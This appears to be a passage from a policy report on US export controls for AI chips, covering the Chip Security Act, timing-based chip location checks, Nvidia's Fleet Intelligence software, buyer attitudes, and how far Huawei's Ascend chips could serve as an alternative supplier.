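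Rehman also thought the deadlines were far too long. If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report on possible methods and until the end of 2027 to issue a final rule. Commerce could then study stronger checks and might not require them until the end of 2030. The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so most chips running in Abu Dhabi or Johor by then would not be covered unless their owners moved or sold them.

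### Progress in Congress

In November 2026, senators were considering the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security measures for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

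On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled for the first time that he supports a group of bills on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so the Chip Security Act has a fairly good chance of becoming law if negotiators include it in this year's. As of early December it was not law, and negotiators could still rewrite it or leave it out.

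### How timing can locate a chip

A location check by timing works because a message cannot travel faster than light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to make sure the right chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the message had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way:

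200 kilometres per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

The chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment at both ends takes time to respond. A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal in the fibre go faster. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a careful check would allow for a smuggler with a radio link. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

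This is precise enough for some borders but not others. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Johor but not in mainland China. The same response time to a server in Dubai would rule out China but not Iran, which is also under a US arms embargo and lies less than 200 kilometres away across the Gulf. To rule out Iran, officials would need a faster reply or other evidence.

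A smuggler could leave a computer in Johor to forward the messages to a chip in Shanghai, but the check would detect the delay from the extra distance. The scheme therefore depends on protecting the chip's secret key, because a smuggler who extracted it could have the computer in Johor sign the replies itself, and the check would fail.

A missing or slow reply is harder to interpret. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a congested network. Huizenga's amendment allows for this by giving companies "reasonable time" to investigate or repair a failed check before they have to report it. Some military data centres have no outside connection, so an audit would suit them better.

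A working location check might have caught the rack of 72 chips that reportedly travelled from Malaysia to Shanghai. It would not prevent remote access, because chips rented that way stay at the location their owner declared.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. In December 2025, Nvidia described the service as opt-in. A small program that the customer installs on its servers sends readings on power use, workload, errors and software settings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The readings help operators find overheating or failing chips. TechSpot reported that the service's dashboard also shows the chips' physical location.

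The program only monitors chips, and Nvidia says it cannot change their settings. Nvidia made the code public so that customers can inspect it. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not use the program to switch off chips that turned up in China, though the data might help the company work out how they got there. A smuggler could also choose not to install the program. Nvidia would then have to notice that a chip it had sold to a customer in Malaysia, for example, was not sending data.

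The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, also uses cryptography to confirm a chip's integrity, according to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the product judges location partly from communication delays, which seems very similar to the timing method. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

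On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence, previously optional, for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, so Core42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia may well count. American cloud companies do not have to use the software, even in their data centres abroad.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, wrote that the records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify their chips' identity and location for those audits. That suggests customers show their records to BIS when asked, and doesn't imply that BIS can watch the chips live. But the data still passes through an American company, which US authorities could order to hand it over. A government that dislikes depending on American cloud services might therefore take little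 comfort in the difference between audits and live monitoring.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, nearly three times the number the US government approved for Humain but a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The figure combines American and foreign customers, so it is little help in judging whether foreign buyers accept the software. Blockchain News named Lambda and IREN as early users. Lambda is American, and IREN is an Australian company that built its business around data centres in North America. Both adopted the software before Nvidia required anyone to use it, and both had ordinary reasons to want a tool that spots faulty chips.

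Nvidia's change of position has more to do with Washington than with its customers. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately taken a different view during technical discussions, and he summed up their reaction as "Yeah, of course we can do this." He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, but its announcement later that month makes his account easier to believe.

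The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face lawmakers' questions about chips reaching China. Huang testified to senators on 3 December that Fleet Intelligence would help to detect smuggling but that "no company alone" could stop it (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

### What buyers have said and done

Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, gave one of the first reactions to the new requirement from the customers' side. His company is an Illinois reseller of Nvidia systems with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for chips. "By all means, we're going to do it," he said.

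He was less happy about the November rule itself. He supported safeguards against "bad players" but said customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

He supported the software only if he got something in return. He also sells chips to data centres and doesn't have to defend national sovereignty to voters, so he gives up little by accepting American software. His answer is weak evidence of how a Malaysian or Saudi cloud company would react, and even weaker evidence of how their governments would. The views of governments in the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia and Europe on location checks have yet to be established.

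Buyers' earlier conduct allows only a cautious guess about how they would react to the Chip Security Act. G42's own plan to verify chip locations suggests that it does not object in principle, at least when it runs the system, and Malaysia might welcome a US record of chip locations if BIS shared it. India's worry about sudden cut-offs suggests that it might object. None of the three was responding to the Act.

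### Whether buyers would refuse

Most of the confident predictions about buyers come from companies with a financial stake. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other opponents fear that the bill would reduce US chip exports, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). By contrast, three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals, new markets and larger chip contracts. They acknowledged in the letter that they would benefit from the bill.

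The main reason for buyers to refuse is distrust. A buyer has to let its servers send data to a foreign company, and a flaw in the software could give hackers a way in. It also has to trust that Congress will not demand more later, which is harder now that Foster has told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter bill in 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. For an Indian company that remembers Microsoft cutting off Nayara Energy, this would be far worse than reporting a location, because US officials might be able to stop chips the company had already paid for.

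China has encouraged this kind of distrust. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied the allegation, and did so again when it announced its monitoring software that December. The dispute may have made officials in other countries warier, but that is a guess. China also had its own reason to raise doubts, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

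Supporters of the checks can reply that honest buyers in Southeast Asia already face the November licence requirements because of other people's smuggling. A data centre that can account for every chip can answer suspicions of diversion more convincingly than one that can only offer a promise. It could also use the records to reassure a bank or find a missing server. Huizenga's amendment also requires Commerce to recommend any changes that would make export rules more flexible for chips with security checks.

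That reply is more persuasive for some buyers than for others. A Malaysian company that now needs licences could gain a lot from faster approval. An Indian company, which needs no licence, would take on a new obligation and get little in return. The same is true of many buyers in Europe and of those in the UAE that already receive chips without a licence.

The promised reward is also uncertain, because Commerce would only have to consider recommending looser rules, and G42's experience suggests that good security does not guarantee chips. Most companies in Southeast Asia would probably accept the software readily if BIS offered quick licences in exchange, but buyers would have much more reason to resent the checks if BIS added them to the present restrictions.

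Huizenga's amendment includes a waiver to address the risk of losing customers. Commerce could drop the requirements if they put an "undue burden" on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if it showed that its existing powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that lack such checks. Buyers who dislike the checks would therefore have little leverage unless rival suppliers could deliver enough chips to make a threat to leave Nvidia believable.

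## What Huawei and other suppliers can offer instead

Huawei is the main alternative supplier of AI chips for buyers that reject US terms. It has tried to sell its Ascend chips abroad since at least 2025, but no foreign sale has been publicly confirmed.

### Huawei's offers abroad

In July 2025 Huawei was offering its older Ascend 910B chip to potential customers in the Gulf and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Huawei was keeping the better 910C for Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips, but it offered foreign customers remote access to 910Cs in China through a system called CloudMatrix 384.

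| Reported | Possible buyer | Huawei chips under discussion | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Customers in the UAE, including an AI university | 910Bs, in the low thousands | No sign of interest |
| July 2025 | Customers in Saudi Arabia, including the state data authority | 910Bs, in the low thousands | Talks, but no known purchase |
| July 2025 | Customers in Thailand | 910Bs, in the low thousands | No known purchase |
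| August 2026 | Egyptian government | 2,008 chips, mostly from the newer 950 series | Egypt announced an Nvidia-based data centre |
| September 2026 | Malaysian government | 910Cs, number unknown | No known decision |

One person told Bloomberg that the talks with the Saudi data authority were advanced. If so, part of the Saudi government was considering Huawei chips a few months before Humain promised US officials that it would never buy from Huawei.

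The Egyptian bid was more ambitious than the 2025 offers. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Huawei had offered 1,408 of its best chips for training models and 600 others for running them, with construction to take 12 months. The US State Department responded by trying to organise a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) reports that Egypt announced a 200-megawatt data centre based on Nvidia technology in September, soon after China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo. It is unclear whether Egypt formally rejected Huawei's bid. The announced price of $1 billion looks low. At $50,000 per GB300, it would buy about 20,000 chips, while 200 megawatts could power nearly 70,000. The price may exclude most of the chips or cover only a first stage.

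Malaysia may come closer to buying Huawei chips. In September 2026 its government was leaning towards using Huawei for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) but had signed nothing, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). This is a more serious sign of hedging than the small Skyvast project of 2025 because the government itself would be the customer.

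Huawei also reportedly planned to launch Ascend chips in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*).

### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950, the flagship for 2026, can perform 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore:

2,000 × 4 = 8,000 TPP

This is about half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and less than a seventh of a GB300's 60,000. On the generous assumption that all the chips in the Egyptian bid were 950s, they would have matched only a small number of GB300s:

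2,008 × 8,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 270 GB300s

They would fit in four Nvidia racks. The US government had approved 35,000 for Humain.

Calculating speed matters less for some work. When a chatbot writes an answer, for example, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, can fetch 4 terabytes per second, half as much as Nvidia's B300 (the processor in the GB300). The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that the 950DT costs about $20,000, also half the B300's price, so a buyer would pay about the same for each unit of memory speed. That price is a guess, and Huawei has recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent. Still, a ministry that wanted to run an existing model for its staff might find Huawei's chips good enough.

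Training a large model is much harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips in one fast network, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers helping, and went back to Nvidia chips. A Gulf or Malaysian company with less experience than DeepSeek would probably struggle more.

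### How many chips Huawei can make

A senior Trump administration official put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, without publishing a method, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000. The official left out a stockpile of 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Each Huawei 910C chip uses two dies, so the stockpile could have supplied more than a million chips, which may explain much of the gap.

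Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, based mainly on how many Huawei could equip with memory. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, and US controls have cut China off from the leading foreign suppliers.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is easier to get | 750,000 |
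| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, gives a much lower earlier target of about 600,000 chips for 2026, but that target covered only one model, the 910C. The smuggling estimate is the least certain part. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

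Epoch AI then converted the chips into H100s by comparing their peak speeds. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. In GB300s it is:

880,000 × 15,800 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 230,000

If the UAE's reported quota of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year were filled entirely with GB300s, it would provide more than twice the computing power of Huawei's total annual output. Huawei could not replace what the UAE hoped to get from Nvidia even if it sold every chip it made to Abu Dhabi.

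Other evidence points to memory as the bottleneck. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity by the end of that year. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) says that in November 2026 Huawei was reportedly telling some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Buyers could also try Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer that aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's capacity and also needs scarce HBM. Some of its growth would therefore come at Huawei's expense.

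### Chinese customers come first

Bloomberg put Chinese demand at more than a million AI processors in 2025 but did not explain the figure. A single customer can now take a large share of Huawei's best chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's production for the whole year.

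Chinese demand for domestic AI chips is likely to grow. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey reported by Fortune (2026) in July, Chinese executives expected to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the next 12 months, up from 30 per cent. These are intentions, which companies can't carry out if suppliers have no chips to sell.

Since the November 2026 US rule on remote access, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). This side effect of the rule helps the United States in the short term, because Malaysian buyers who now need US licences and might look to Huawei will have to compete for its chips with some of China's richest companies.

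Huawei could still prioritise a few foreign customers. The Straits Times describes a campaign, backed by the Chinese government, to export Chinese technology. The Egyptian order would have given Huawei its first showcase abroad while taking only about 0.1 per cent of its 2026 output.

### The May 2025 warning about Ascend chips

A foreign buyer that does get Ascend chips takes a legal risk. On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that using certain Chinese AI chips could break US law, and named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The Commerce Department had first said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" could be a violation. It removed the phrase after China objected, but the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad", so the change probably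 made little practical difference.

BIS reasons that Huawei probably used American software to design the chips, or its manufacturers used equipment based on American technology. The foreign direct product rule would then apply, and producing the chips would probably have required BIS licences. If nobody obtained them, the chips are the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item they know is connected to a violation.

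Buyers would find it hard to claim they did not know of a violation. Lichtenbaum (2025), who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS's warning made the whole industry aware that a violation was highly probable, which is enough to count as knowledge. BIS similarly made it risky for anyone to service certain aircraft in 2022, when it listed those that had apparently flown to Russia in breach of its rules.

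BIS tells buyers to check with their supplier that the necessary licences exist. Huawei is very unlikely to have them. The only exemption is for companies that obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

The 950 series is not on the list, but the warning probably covers it. BIS called the list illustrative and applied the warning to any Chinese-designed chip that meets its control thresholds. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the 950 has 8,000.

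The possible penalties include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. A company like G42 would probably fear losing its export privileges most, because it could then lose its supply of Nvidia chips, so Ascend chips are a poor hedge against losing that supply.

The warning may also deter companies whose help a buyer would need to switch to Ascend chips. BIS officials have told industry groups that supplying a part for an Ascend server, or updating software that supports the chip, could count as a violation. Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier may never handle the chip. A cautious bank or software company might still refuse to help.

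BIS would find it harder to punish a foreign government than a company. It could hardly fine a Malaysian ministry without causing a diplomatic row, but since November 2026 it has been able to delay approving Malaysia's licences for Nvidia chips.

### Chinese cloud services and open models

The simplest way for a buyer to use Chinese computing power without importing chips is to rent it in China, as Huawei proposed with CloudMatrix. But data would then leave the buyer's country, so this wouldn't suit a government that wants more control over its data. BIS could also argue that renting an Ascend chip counts as using it.

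Chinese companies can keep data local in their data centres abroad, but they cannot freely buy advanced American chips (Liu, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, 2026). Huawei could install its own Ascend chips instead. The head of its Latin American cloud business said in June 2026 that Huawei was considering this in the region (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). A Brazilian company could then rent Ascend chips in Brazil.

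Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, but Lee found that much of the work was in surveillance and smart cities. The largest contract with a public value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022, though many deals have undisclosed terms and some could be larger. By comparison, the 35,000 chips approved for Humain would cost about $1.75 billion at $50,000 each.

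Openly released Chinese models are much easier to adopt. They can replace an American AI service, as Indian companies were considering in 2026, but they can't replace Nvidia's chips.

### Home-designed chips and other American suppliers

Designing chips at home takes years and still leaves a country dependent on foreign factories, as India's projects show. South Korean companies such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI already sell AI chips for running models. But Samsung and TSMC make those chips using American technology, so US controls could also cover the more powerful ones.

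AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm can deliver sooner. Their chips are as subject to BIS export controls as Nvidia's, but they protect buyers against Nvidia's own decisions. For instance, Nvidia's new requirement that foreign cloud companies use its location software does not apply to AMD chips. A buyer that disliked the software could switch to AMD, at least until Congress or BIS required location checks from every supplier.

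### Do strict conditions drive buyers to Huawei?

In mid-2025 Trump administration officials disagreed about what Huawei's small offers meant. Some wanted to approve Gulf chip sales quickly, before Huawei could win customers with a few thousand chips and sell them many more later. Others thought the offers showed that the United States could take its time and insist on better security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers that they "shouldn't take too much comfort" in China's low chip output, because China had global ambitions.

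Nvidia has long warned about losing customers to Chinese suppliers. In November 2025 it said US rules were leaving China's market to "rapidly growing foreign competitors", according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports*. That is a fair description of China, where Nvidia could not sell its best chips and regulators were telling companies to buy Chinese ones. But it doesn't show that a Saudi or Thai company would leave Nvidia because it had to file reports.

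The Gulf is a reasonable test of whether delays push buyers to Huawei. G42 and Humain waited six months after the May 2025 announcements for their first approvals under Trump, while Huawei was looking for customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Neither company is known to have bought a single Ascend chip, and both accepted US security conditions to get Nvidia's. So the officials who wanted to take their time were right about these two companies.

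However, both companies had good reason to expect eventual approval. The test therefore shows that large buyers will put up with delay and conditions, but it doesn't show what they would do if the United States refused them outright. In China, where the United States does refuse to sell the best chips, Huawei has more orders than it can fill.

Malaysia does not fit either side's argument very well. When its government was leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, most Malaysian companies could still import Nvidia chips without a licence. Strict terms had therefore not driven the government away, although reports of a planned US rule had been circulating for more than a year. The project was meant to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). A government with that aim might want a second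 supplier no matter how easy the first supplier's terms were.

The project is also small enough for Huawei to supply. If Malaysia spent half the budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 12,000, or roughly 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of 910Cs for 2026. Huawei cannot replace Nvidia for the UAE's plans, but it could for some governments that want one modest data centre.

A Huawei bid in Egypt worth about 270 GB300s was enough to make the State Department bring in three of America's largest technology companies. Other small countries may conclude that inviting Huawei to bid is a good way to get American attention. There is no public evidence that Egypt got easier security conditions as a result, and its Nvidia chips would still need US licences.

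The evidence so far suggests that US officials can demand a lot from buyers who want tens of thousands of advanced chips. They have less leverage over a government that needs a few thousand, mainly to run existing models, although the May 2025 warning gives even that government a reason to hesitate before buying from Huawei instead.

### If Chinese output grows

Huawei's output could fall before it grows. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei might make the equivalent of 1 million H100s a year by 2028, only slightly more than in 2026 and about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if smuggled memory amounted to ten times China's own supply, Huawei's output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

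The picture changes by 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI's rough calculation gives Huawei the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. Suppose it made 12 million and exported a tenth of them:

1,200,000 × 15,800 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 316,000 GB300s

That is about nine times what the US government approved for Humain in 2025. A country satisfied with 2025 levels of computing power could probably get it from Huawei, if its companies were willing to risk US penalties. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind, so a country that wanted to train leading models would probably still need Nvidia.

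US officials therefore have the most leverage to demand security conditions in the next two or three years. Smaller buyers now report their chip counts and screen their customers because they worry about losing the next shipment of American chips, but after that period they may worry less.
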